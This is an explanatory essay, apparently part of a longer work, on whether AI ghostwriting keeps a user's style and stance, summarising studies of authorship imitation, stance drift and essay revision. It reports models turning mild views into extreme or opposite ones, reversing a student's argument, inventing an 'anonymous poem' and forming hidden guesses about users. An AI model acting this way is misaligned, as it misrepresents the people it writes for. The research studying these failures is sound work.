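The developers' published rules for their models also distinguish arguing for a view from holding it. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, includes a rule titled "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and another telling the model to assume an objective point of view. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". OpenAI has revised the document several times since, including on 18 August 2026, and the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* don't mention dropping the rule on perspectives.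 Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions and doesn't count persuasive writing requested by a user as lying. Anthropic also wants Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it doesn't hold. Written rules don't guarantee behaviour, but in *SpecEval* (2025), which used other models as judges, OpenAI's models followed the statement on presenting varied political opinions relatively well, though they did worse on the one about avoiding political manipulation.

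### Filling the gaps a user leaves

The mother gave the chatbot two lines of notes, so to write a page-long letter it may have to take a position on things she never mentioned, such as whether the ban covers lunchtime, who keeps the phones, and what happens to a pupil who hides one. Any answer will favour some priorities over others. According to the gap-filling argument, a writer who lacks her priorities will use its own, so only a writer who shares them will choose as she would.

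Some evidence suggests that models have default leanings. When Ghate and colleagues gave their six models no information about the user, the models tended to prefer replies that treated religion as unimportant and put less weight on authority and national pride. Most also preferred long, formal replies. A chatbot writing a letter for a parent who wants the school to have more authority might assume the opposite view wherever she hasn't stated hers.

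A writer who doesn't share a client's values can still fill a gap in what the client has said by working out what the client would say. People often predict the choices of relatives they disagree with. A woman may think phones do no harm in school and still know that her sister, a mother who wants them banned, would make an exception for a pupil with a sick parent.

A defender of the argument could answer that prediction works for familiar cases but fails for new ones. Suppose a writer has learned only that the mother approves of medical exceptions. That writer might extend the exception to a pupil with epilepsy but miss the pupil whose parent is ill, while someone who cared about the children as she does would think of both. Caring about something does direct a person's attention to it, but here the writer needs to understand why the mother wants the exception. The sister can understand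 that while believing that a simple rule would be better.

Sharing the mother's values wouldn't be enough either. Two parents can both care about concentration and about children the rule might harm, yet disagree over lunchtime because they weigh these concerns differently or know different schools. A ghostwriter who shares a client's values may even be more careless about gaps in what the client has said, since his own answer will seem obvious to him.

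A widely used chatbot couldn't share the values of everyone it writes for. The same model drafts letters for parents who want a ban and for parents who oppose one, and it can't hold both sets of values at once. If it adopted each parent's values only while writing their letter, that would be hard to distinguish from modelling those values without holding them.

Modelling a user's values is also difficult. Ghate and colleagues described each user's values in about 200 statements and preferred style in four more. Given this full profile, the best models picked the right reply less than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Given only the relevant statements, they were right more than 99% of the time. That second figure is partly a result of the design, because the study kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 could sort perfectly using the relevant facts. Still, the gap suggests that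 the models had trouble finding the relevant statements in the full profile. One relevant sentence from a user might help a model more than a long file of the user's opinions.

It could get that sentence by asking her. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists asking clarifying questions "when necessary" among the default behaviours in the first version of the company's rules. The mother's answer is better evidence than a prediction, and it is up to date. But answering questions takes effort. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed computer scientists who use AI tools to write research reports and found that they disliked follow-up questions because they had to explain their needs again for every request. One participant in the later interviews wanted a system to learn about them once and "then act accordingly".

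A question may also prompt an opinion that the mother didn't have. If she has never thought about lunchtime, she may say "yes, include it" just to get the letter finished, and the board will mistake her quick reply for a considered view.

The assistant can simply leave the gap open, an option missing from the gap-filling argument. The letter can favour a ban without mentioning lunchtime, as many letters from parents would. A sensible assistant would use what it knows about her to decide which gaps matter, ask about the one or two that would change her position, and say nothing about the others.

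### Stereotypes and outdated profiles

Students in ancient Greek schools practised ethopoeia by writing speeches for types of people, such as "what a farmer would say when first seeing a ship". The teacher Aelius Theon advised them that a soldier should sound different from a farmer, and that people from Laconia, the region around Sparta, used few words while those from Attica were talkative. This advice is useful for an invented character, but a real client might not speak like others of the same occupation or region.

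A chatbot that knows the mother only as a woman in her forties from a rural district is in the same position as those students. Large surveys don't solve the problem, because differences between national averages reveal little about one person. Ghate and colleagues built their user profiles around ten survey questions that capture 70–75% of the variation between countries. One of their simulated users says that God isn't important in their life but also values traditional norms for children. A writer who knew only that this user was secular would get their view of schooling wrong.

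Writing style is also an unreliable guide to values. Dionysius thought the general Iphicrates had written two of the speeches attributed to Lysias, partly because they contained so much army slang. The slang was reasonable evidence that a soldier wrote them, but weak evidence of what that soldier thought about any particular law.

Balepur and colleagues tested profiles based on more than demographics. Their research tool, MyScholarQA, uses papers that a researcher has chosen to infer the person's knowledge, research style, writing style, audience and positions. While checking profiles of simulated users, they found that the model had flagged "slightly awkward phrasing" in some papers and suggested that the author might not be a native English speaker. No study participant received such a remark. In a ghostwriting tool, a hidden guess like this could affect the wording of every letter, or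 the views the model attributes to the user, and the user would have no way to object.

In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists reviewed what the tool had inferred and written for them, and were satisfied with 73% of it. Some were surprised by how well it had identified positions they would claim. But 17.9% of the problems they found in their profiles were claims that applied to only part of their work, and 12.2% were false contrasts, which described someone as one thing and not another when the person was both. A ghostwriting tool could make the same mistakes with the mother's emails. If she once complained about a homework app, her profile might describe her as distrustful of technology in schools.

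Participants could also choose papers they admired but hadn't written. Emails carry a similar risk, since replies often quote other people's words. Automatic checks may not catch such errors. Four models that Balepur and colleagues used as judges predicted participants' satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common answer.

Even an accurate profile goes out of date. Suppose the mother wrote one of her five emails when her son was nine, telling the school that phones were a matter for parents, and has since changed her mind. A model that gives the old email as much weight as her new notes might understate her support for a ban, or add a line about parental choice that she no longer believes.

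A stored profile makes this worse because it affects every later request. If she accepts a draft that contains a view she gave up, the draft may become a new sample of her writing, which would make that view look current. MyScholarQA lets users edit or switch off individual inferences, which helps if they remember to check them.

The mother's chatbot could instead take its wording from her old emails and its opinions only from today's notes. This would prevent the most obvious errors but not all of them, because her wording also expresses some of her commitments. She may have written "I'd lean towards" in emails about bake sales and bus times, where she didn't much mind the outcome. If she now feels strongly about the medical exception, the same phrase would make her sound less sure than she is.

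## Tests of how well models imitate a person's writing

Researchers who test imitation usually separate wording from content. They give a model samples of a person's writing to show the style, and a neutral summary of what the new text should be about. They then decide whether the result sounds like that person.

### How researchers score an imitation

Judging each imitation by reading it is too slow for a study with hundreds of authors and thousands of texts, so most studies borrow methods that forensic linguists use to work out who wrote a disputed text.

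An authorship attribution program is trained on several people's writing to predict which of them wrote a new text. An imitation succeeds if the program picks the person imitated, but the program may be detecting subject rather than style. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) had such programs pick five likely authors from a list of 50 journalists. The five included the right journalist for 84–88% of articles that models had written from a summary alone, without seeing any of the journalist's work. The journalists covered different subjects, so the programs probably identified them by subject.

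In authorship verification, a program decides whether two texts have the same author. A related tool, LUAR, instead scores how similar the texts are, up to a maximum of 1. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts by the same person get similar lists. Sawant tested LUAR on genuine blog posts, and it rated a pair by one blogger above a pair by two different bloggers 76% of the time. With five posts on each side, the figure rose to 96%. LUAR therefore works on human writing, but its score doesn't show which writing habits it reflects, and some may be ones no reader would notice.

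A language model can also act as the judge. Sawant had a model read ten of a blogger's posts and write five yes-or-no questions about their style, which it then answered for each generated text. Such judgments are easy to understand but unstable. When Sawant repeated the question-writing step for ten bloggers, the model wrote largely different questions each time.

Writers can rate the text themselves. Unlike a program, they know how they want to sound, but they may not notice their own habits. AI detectors only estimate whether a machine wrote a text, and a text can pass as human without sounding like anyone in particular.

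Across 1,000 generated texts, Sawant found almost no agreement between the LUAR score, the judge's answers about style and the match in common function words. The correlations were below 0.07, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A claim that a model "writes like you" therefore depends heavily on which score was used.

### The authorship gap

Sawant had Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized model, write five posts for each of 50 bloggers using each of four methods. The first four rows of the table show the scores for each method, and the last two show the same scores for genuine posts.

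| Text compared with the blogger's posts | LUAR similarity | Style questions answered "yes" | Judged to be by the same author |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.484 | 38% | 22% |
| Five sample posts | 0.508 | 43% | 31% |
| Style profile | 0.502 | 54% | 29% |
| Samples, contrasting authors and features | 0.494 | 45% | 36% |
| Genuine posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 43% | 30% |
| Genuine posts by other bloggers | 0.626 | 39% | 7% |

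Measured by LUAR, all four methods produced imitations that were, on average, less like the blogger's own writing than a different blogger's posts were. Sawant calls this the authorship gap. The best method scored only 0.024 higher than no personalization.

The samples did have some effect. When Sawant compared the generated texts only with each other, LUAR usually identified which ones imitated the same blogger. But even texts that imitated different bloggers had an average similarity of 0.858, far above the 0.626 for posts by different people. The model seems to have kept its own style and varied it slightly for each blogger.

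The model judge rated the imitations more favorably, particularly those written from a style profile. These texts matched 54% of the style questions, while the blogger's own posts matched 43%. This is probably because one model lists the blogger's striking features for the writer to follow and another lists them for the judge to check, so a text can score well by following instructions. The judge also accepted more texts from the contrasting-authors method than genuine posts by the blogger, which makes it a poor guide to authenticity.

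Part of the gap may come from the format. The model was asked for a short post of two or three paragraphs, whereas the bloggers wrote whatever they liked between 1999 and 2004. LUAR's developers also didn't train it on machine-written text. Sawant acknowledges both problems, and had no human readers check the scores. A second model, tested on ten bloggers, also scored below the level for different human authors, but both models were mid-sized and compressed to run on one computer.

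One of the bloggers wrote devotional posts and habitually quoted a specific poem with full attribution. For a post about a poem by John Henry Newman, the version written from a style profile had a suitable religious tone, but the model made up an "anonymous poem" found in an old prayer book. Someone who published that text would be claiming an experience they never had, and none of the scores in the table would reflect this error.

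### News and email, blogs and forums

Wang and colleagues used writing by 400 authors in four genres: news articles, emails from the energy company Enron, Reddit posts and personal blogs. They gave six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by the same author. They also ran four of the models without the samples. The table shows how often verification programs classified the model's version and the original as being by the same author.

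| Genre | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in structured genres but struggle with informal writing. The news results are weaker evidence of imitation than the email results, because a model that had never seen the journalist's work did almost as well as one that had (right-hand column). Standard news prose may already be close to how models write, or the programs that judged authorship may have relied on the subject. For email, giving the model writing samples raised the verification rate by about 11 points, and the share of emails for which attribution programs listed the right author among their top five rose from 27–29% to 56–62%.

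The ranking of genres also depends on the measure. The verification programs had rated the models worst on blogs, but the models did best on blogs in a smaller follow-up. In it, Wang and colleagues compared texts from three models with profiles of each author based on countable features of vocabulary, grammar and punctuation. Blog imitations were closer to the right author's profile than to other authors' profiles 83% of the time, compared with 60% for news. For genuine texts in the full study, the figures were 82% for blogs and 69% for news.

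Another GPT-4o experiment suggests how much subject matter can help an imitation. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, used a single source text for all the target authors in each collection, so the subject gave no clue to which author was being imitated. The imitations did not fool established verification systems. The same model may have done so well on news and email for Wang and colleagues partly because they gave it a summary of something the author had really written.

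Wang and colleagues gave the models between two and ten samples, and the number made little difference to the scores. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the imitations worse. For email, the share of imitations with the right author in the top five fell from 69% to 36%. They suspect that samples on one subject show too little of a person's range. If so, the mother might get a better imitation from five emails on varied subjects than from five about phones.

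### Newer models and copied sentences

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models available in January 2026. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers whose style varied least between reviews, which should have made imitation easier. Each model received three of a reviewer's reviews, about 2,100 words altogether, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. An imitation passed if its LUAR distance from the samples was below the threshold that best separates pairs of reviews by the same person from pairs by different people.

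Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. Newer models have come out since, so these rates may be out of date, but they give little sign that general progress in models had solved the problem by then.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples under the simpler of two prompts, and 690 under the other, which told it not to copy. When Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's own reviews with one another, they found 58 identical sentences in all.

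Copying is a particular problem in a text that expresses opinions. One exact match was "happy with this purchase I would buy this again". The reviewer had written that about a product they owned, but the new review was about a different kind of product. LUAR would score the imitation higher for using the reviewer's own wording, even though the reviewer never expressed that opinion about the new product. A chatbot could likewise copy an opinion from one of the mother's old emails and apply it to a different subject.

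The reviewers reused their favourite phrases across subjects more than the five models other than Gemini did, so a model that avoided all repetition would also imitate them poorly.

Gupta and Ishihara also looked at which reviewers were easiest to imitate. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference, but for five of the six models, the imitation was closer when a reviewer's samples were more like each other. Someone who writes differently to her sister than to the school would be harder to imitate than these reviewers were.

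All these tests relied on prompts. Sawant thinks that closing the authorship gap probably requires further training on a person's writing, and Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier work that found such training effective. They also cite an experiment by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks, using open models, fooled verification systems up to 78% of the time. The low pass rates therefore reflect what a typical user gets by pasting in a few samples, and a determined impersonator could probably do better.

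### Editing a draft back into one's own style

A user can also fix the style by editing the model's draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 81 people, using texts in which people want to sound like themselves, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Participants began each task by listing the details they wanted to include. For some tasks, they then wrote the text alone. For others, they received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini and edited it for at least two minutes to reflect their own style. The model was given no samples of their writing, so the study tested their editing, not the model's skill at imitation.

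Participants' edits moved the texts about half a standard deviation closer to their own unassisted writing on LUAR, and away from typical model output. The texts also moved more towards the style of the participant who edited them than towards other people's, so the participants were doing more than making the drafts sound generally human. One participant changed "cozy" to "comfortable", and another cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Even apparent typing errors brought the texts closer to the writers' own style.

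Editing did not fully restore the participants' own style. The edited texts were still much closer to model-written text than to the participants' unassisted writing. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than the same person's unassisted writing, because different people left in many of the same features of the model's style.

However, the participants on average rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than the texts they had written themselves. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the LUAR scores (0.24). After the study, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a draft like this when personal style matters, 20 would prefer to write alone, and 3 would use the draft unedited.

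Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. Participants may have removed well-known signs of AI writing, such as dashes and the word "dive", but missed subtler ones, or LUAR may register features that people don't regard as part of their style. The study had only two unassisted texts per person for comparison, written for different tasks, so it may have underestimated how well the editing worked. Participants also used invented details and never sent the texts to anyone.

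Asking someone who knows the writer, such as the mother's sister, would help to decide between these explanations. If she noticed nothing odd in the edited letter, the remaining traces would matter less. But Baumler and colleagues didn't ask people who knew the author, and neither did the researchers who studied bloggers, journalists and reviewers. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier experiments in which readers failed to detect imitations of individual authors, so a low LUAR score doesn't mean that readers will notice.

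Some of the edits changed more than style. Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the texts, and some added explicitly religious language to eulogies and condolence letters. A reference to God in a eulogy can reflect a person's beliefs about death as well as their writing style. LUAR would register the change in wording but not whether the text expressed the person's actual beliefs.

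### Scoring style and values separately

A letter could do well on all these scores and still contain the word "must". Sawant gave the model summaries meant to state only a post's topic, so the model often had to invent the blogger's opinion, and nobody checked what it invented. Wang and colleagues checked that the generated texts stayed close in meaning to the originals, but they used general measures of similarity, on which a mild letter and a firm letter about the same phone ban would probably look almost identical.

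Two studies score style and values separately. In one, Ghate and colleagues had six models choose between finished replies. Four were general chat models acting as judges, and two were reward models trained specifically for scoring. Telling the models about either the user's values or the user's preferred style raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. Information about values helped the chat models more, while the reward models did better on style. Reasoning before choosing improved GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5–6 points when it had to match values, but helped less with style.

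These differences, and the models' tendency to follow style when it conflicted with values, suggest that matching a style and matching values are partly separate abilities. The tendency was strongest in one of the specialised scorers, which favoured style by almost 47 percentage points. But six models are too few to show whether models that are better at one are generally better at the other, and the main results include no such correlation. The styles were also ones that a user likes to read, which may differ from how the user writes. The mother, for example, may enjoy long, formal replies from a chatbot but write short, dry emails herself.

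*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing ghostwriting by having models predict what real people said. The people were two US Supreme Court justices, two British prime ministers, two podcast hosts and two Reddit users. For each new moment in a conversation, a model received eight similar moments from the person's past, each with a reconstruction of the thinking behind the person's reply, and then wrote the next reply.

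The reconstructed thinking can fit a reply without explaining it. In Zhu and colleagues' example, a person orders orange juice. Thirst would explain ordering water just as well, while liking orange juice explains the actual choice. Their method therefore generates four possible trains of thought, gives each one to a model that hasn't seen the real reply, and keeps the one that lets the model reconstruct that reply most accurately.

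A judge model then compared the predictions with what the person really said. It scored three things separately:

- style, meaning surface features such as sentence length, formality and hedging
- intent, which includes the information conveyed and the stance on the immediate topic
- values, meaning the stable beliefs and principles behind the reply

With ties excluded, predictions made with the selected thoughts beat those made with a single unselected train of thought 54.7% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 53.5% for GPT-5-mini. A judge from another model family put the Qwen3-8B figure at 52.1%. Two human raters compared 100 pairs of GPT-5-mini's replies and preferred those made with the selected thoughts 60.7% of the time. A smaller model with extra training reached 70%, though only on the prime ministers.

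Zhu and colleagues report that the method generally won more than half of the comparisons on each of style, intent and values. These results don't show that success on style predicts success on values, because the predictions that won on style may not have been the ones that won on values, and the paper reports no correlation between the scores. A correlation could also have come from the judging, since the judge gave all its verdicts on a pair of replies in one response, and a good impression of the style could have affected its verdict on values. A win also shows only that one prediction was closer than the other, and both could be far from what the person thinks.

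Values are also hard to infer from a single remark, and the justices' questions averaged only 15 to 18 words. The judge could mark a dimension as impossible to assess, but any verdict it gave on values was its own interpretation, which the justices had no chance to confirm or correct.

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) had participants reply to a real Reddit post and then describe their reply's stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and communication style, each in a separate answer of at least ten words. People can misdescribe their own values, just as the editing study suggests they misjudge their own style. Still, with such descriptions from enough people, researchers could check whether a model is more accurate about the values of people whose style it copies better.

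## Tests of whether models keep the position they are given

To test for errors like the "must" in the mother's letter, researchers choose a position, ask a model to write a text expressing it, and check which position a reader finds in the text.

### Writing a position and reading it back

Liu and colleagues built a direct test of this kind. They took 112 propositions from a collection of debate topics, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and ran the same steps for each:

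1. A model receives the proposition, the five options from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and a letter that marks one of them. It writes an argument of up to 100 words for that stance, without naming the option.
2. The same model, with no record of the first step, receives the proposition and the argument. It picks the option that matches the argument's stance.
3. The researchers repeat both steps 100 times for each of the five starting stances.

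The results form a transition matrix, with five rows for the stance given and five columns for the stance read back. Each cell holds the probability that the row's stance is read back as the column's. If models always kept the stance they were given, the diagonal cells would all be 1 and the rest 0.

The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal cells over the five stances and all 112 propositions. Guessing at random would score 0.2, and a model that never lost a stance would score 1. For GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that Liu and colleagues tested in March 2026, the calculation is:

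(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593

The five numbers differ so much that the average describes none of them well. The table breaks them down, and its last column shows the best result Liu and colleagues got by changing the model's instructions and settings.

| Stance given to GPT-5.4 | Read back unchanged | Read back as more extreme | Read back as the opposite side | Unchanged, best settings |
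|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% | – | 0.2% | 96.1% |
| Agree | 14.7% | 77.7% | 7.6% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 70.3% | – | – | 60.7% |
| Disagree | 13.6% | 86.3% | 0.1% | 66.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% | – | 1.1% | 91.8% |
| Average of all five | 59.3% | 32.8% | 1.8% | 77.5% |

GPT-5.4 almost always kept strong views but lost moderate ones, like the mother's, about six times in seven. The overall rate of 0.593 weights all five stances equally, but real users may not be spread evenly across them. If every parent in a town mildly favoured or mildly opposed a phone ban, the rate would be about 0.14.

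None of the nine models scored above 0.7 with the standard instructions. GPT-4.1 scored highest at 0.686, followed by Llama-3.3-70B (0.683) and Llama-4-Maverick (0.673). The much older GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest at 0.438, but newer models do not always score higher, as GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-4.1. Llama-4-Maverick was the only model that kept each stance at least half the time.

### Polarization, flipping and deviation from neutrality

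Three patterns account for most of the lost stances. Polarization, in which a moderate stance becomes extreme, was the most common for seven of the nine models. It made up about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's drift.

Polarization was more common than moderation in all nine models, and GPT-5.4 almost never read strong views as moderate. Difficulty judging strength would not by itself explain this pattern, because it would produce errors in both directions.

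Deviation from neutrality means that a model turns a neutral stance into an opinion on one side. GPT-5.4 did this with 29.7% of its neutral arguments, and GPT-3.5-turbo did it with 68.7%.

The most serious error is flipping, in which the model turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse. It was the least common error for GPT-5.4 but the most common for GPT-3.5-turbo and gemma-3n-E4B, a small Google model, which each flipped the position in about 18% of all trials.

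Liu and colleagues read some of the arguments and found that models sometimes mishandled propositions with several negations, or mistook a cautious argument in favour for an argument against. Flips and misreadings were also common with propositions that contained words such as "ban". These observations are informal, but the mother's letter, a cautious argument for a ban, has two of the three features.

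### Attempts to reduce the drift

Most of the remedies made little difference. With GPT-4o-mini, which started at 0.570, Liu and colleagues tried:

- reading each argument five times with the options in a different order (0.569)
- including worked examples in the instructions (0.573)
- having the model name the stance before choosing a letter (0.559; the text of the paper gives 0.589, but the rates for the five stances average to the lower figure)
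- having the model check its work against the stance and revise it (0.586)

The self-check helped GPT-5.4 slightly more, raising its rate from 0.593 to 0.613. Telling the model to check as an impartial third party raised the rate to 0.637. When Liu and colleagues also had the model reason at medium effort before answering, the rate rose to 0.775, the highest in the study.

Most of that last gain came from the moderate stances (see table). Results for the neutral stance got worse, falling from 72.1% to 60.7% when the model reasoned for longer. Polarization was still the most common pattern, at 11.9% of all trials.

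Liu and colleagues changed the instructions and reasoning effort for both the writing and reading steps at the same time. The gain could have come from better arguments, better reading or both, so it is hard to say how much a person would benefit from choosing a reasoning mode to draft a letter.

### Errors in the writing and errors in the reading

The same uncertainty affects the main result and is the study's chief weakness as evidence about ghostwriting. The stance preservation rate can fall either because the model wrote the wrong argument or because it misread a good one. If people on the school board read the mother's letter themselves, only the first error affects what they read.

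To separate drift in writing from misreading, Liu and colleagues had nine people label the stances of 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments without help from AI. All the arguments concerned the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", with 20 for each starting stance. The researchers treated the label that most of the nine chose as an argument's true stance. By that standard, GPT-5.4 drifted from the starting stance when writing 26 of the arguments and misread the stance of 53. Some arguments drifted at both steps.

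The errors differed sharply by stance. When GPT-5.4 had to disagree mildly, people read all 20 of its arguments as mild disagreement, but the model read all 20 as strong disagreement. People also recognised 19 of the 20 arguments meant to express strong disagreement. GPT-5.4 had therefore written the two strengths differently enough for people to tell them apart, and the polarization on the disagreeing side came entirely from how the model read the arguments.

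When asked to mildly support abandoning AI, the model wrote 20 arguments that all opposed it. One began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." Yet the model could argue for abandoning AI when the instruction was forceful enough. It wrote 20 arguments that strongly agreed with abandoning AI, and people correctly identified their position.

One proposition is too few to show how much of the overall drift occurs in the writing, and this one is unusual. GPT-5.4 turned mild agreement into disagreement every time on this proposition, but only 7.6% of the time across all 112. An AI model may also respond differently to a proposition about abandoning AI. Still, the check makes it unsafe to conclude that human readers would think GPT-5.4 had exaggerated 78% of mildly worded letters.

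It also suggests that a perfect score is an unrealistic target. Individual annotators matched the majority label 74.3% of the time, even though their own votes helped determine it. GPT-5.4 matched it 47.2% of the time. Some of the "drift" between "Agree" and "Agree strongly" therefore comes from people applying the scale differently.

Reading errors still matter when the recipient uses a chatbot. If the school district received 200 letters and had a model tally the parents' positions, the model could put a mild letter that the mother wrote without AI help in the "strongly agree" column.

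Two features of the test probably make moderate stances harder to keep than in ordinary use. The model received only a letter standing for a stance, the least detailed of the four levels of input, with no notes, reasons or writing samples. The model was also told not to mention the option, so it had to convey mildness indirectly. The mother's own "I'd lean towards" is close to naming the option, and a model given notes containing that phrase could have repeated it.

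### Revising an essay someone has already written

In other cases, a person writes the whole text and wants only a revision. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using essays by 86 university students. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the students argued for or against self-driving cars as if writing for a local newspaper. Each student then revised the essay using an expert's comments.

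Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own. In the main analysis, the models also received the expert's comments. The researchers used five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand on its ideas.

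The models changed the first drafts much more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' changes varied. In general revisions, the models' versions had 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones than the first drafts, while the students changed each category of emotional language by less than 5%. The models also cut pronouns by 40–60%, which removed much of the first-person writing.

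Some edits altered the argument. One student listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding that the benefits were greater. GPT-5-mini kept the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed development and regulation. A reader of the new version would not learn how seriously the student took the objections. The mother's letter lost its medical exception in much the same way.

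Claude 3.5 Haiku made a worse change while revising for grammar. A student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The model reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. It also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

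Abdulhai and colleagues write that models frequently changed the essays' conclusions and that the revised essays tended to support self-driving cars. They base this on a qualitative reading with examples, and do not report how many essays switched sides. The examples show that such changes happen, but someone deciding whether to trust a model with a draft also needs to know how often.

### Requests for minimal edits and grammar corrections

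The paper's detailed results support a weaker version of the claim in its abstract that models significantly alter meaning even when told to correct only the grammar.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are lists of numbers like LUAR's but reflect content instead of authorship. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and measured how far each revision had moved from the first draft. When asked only to revise for grammar, the three models moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013. When the models also had the expert's comments, the shift was about three times as large, at 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini.

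The expert's comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that received them along with a request to revise for grammar had conflicting instructions. Some of its changes to the content may have been attempts to follow the comments. The expert is unlikely to have wanted Claude 3.5 Haiku to reverse the comparison, but the comments may well have prompted the extra condition. The result without comments is more relevant to someone who pastes in a finished letter and wants only the spelling and grammar fixed, and the average change in that result was small.

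The "minimal" instruction, "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", also limited only the length, so a model was free to replace every sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed more vocabulary under this instruction than when asked for a general revision, averaging 0.570 against 0.476 on a scale where the students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. These results show what happens when people ask for a rewrite, as many do, but not that models ignore a request to change as little as possible.

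### Distance as a measure of meaning

Like the similarity measures in tests of imitation, embeddings can miss a change to a single word, such as "must". They can also register a large change when a revision replaces a personal story with statistics but still supports the same side.

The same measurements can also support opposite conclusions. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had newer models rewrite 300 personal stories and compared each story with its rewrite using MiniLM, one of the two embedding programs that Abdulhai and colleagues used. The average similarity, where 1 is the maximum, was 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random pairs of stories scored 0.22. Van Nuenen concluded that the models had mainly changed the style and kept the content.

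The difference comes largely from what the rewrite is compared with. It looks almost identical to the original when the baseline is a random story, but like a large departure when the baseline is a student's light revision of the same essay. Both descriptions can be accurate, and neither shows whether a reader would attribute the same opinion to the writer.

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, also report that models keep the core content of texts they polish and rewrite. Their three studies cover more than 880,000 texts. The main loss they describe is in variety, with differences between texts in writing complexity shrinking by 21–50%. A letter supporting a phone ban could keep its core content in this sense and still lose the medical exception.

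Readers can catch such changes, though they may disagree about them. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tested grammar and fluency corrections on claims from machine learning papers, with an instruction to preserve the meaning. Annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. A scientific claim usually states one checkable result, so this is an easier case than a letter in which the strength of the opinion depends on tone.

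### Letting people decide how much help to take

Real users choose when to use a model and what to keep from its output. To study this, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and 55 to write with GPT-4o-mini available in the same window, to use however they liked.

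Of the 55 participants who used the model, Abdulhai and colleagues classed 28 as light users and 27 as heavy users. The light users reported that the model had generated less than 40% of their essay, and the chat records supported this. Many of them asked the model only for information or criticism, and 12 of the 55 refused to let it generate any of the text.

GPT-4o then sorted the essays by whether they answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. Heavy users wrote neutral essays 68.9% more often than the group that had no AI, a shift away from polarization. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, for example, the share among heavy users would be about 51%.

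The comparison is also no longer randomized, because participants were randomly assigned access to the model but the heavy users chose to rely on it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more likely to let the model write for them, and they might have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would have avoided this problem, though the light users would have diluted any effect.

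The questionnaire before the task asked about attitudes to AI and writing habits, but not whether participants thought money leads to happiness. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their actual opinions, but without a record of those opinions, a neutral essay could equally be accurate. Before asking the model to make a draft clearer, one light user had already written that the answer "may depend" on other things in a person's life.

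A model could still make an essay more neutral. When another participant asked how money leads to happiness, GPT-4o-mini's reply described the relationship as "complex and multifaceted" and ended with a list of other factors that matter. A writer who pastes in such a reply has a neutral essay unless they add an opinion.

Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and their essays contained about half as many pronouns. They rated their essays as much less in their own voice and somewhat less creative than people without AI did, but they were about as satisfied with them. If the mother felt the same way, she might still send a letter that didn't sound like her.

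### Peer reviews

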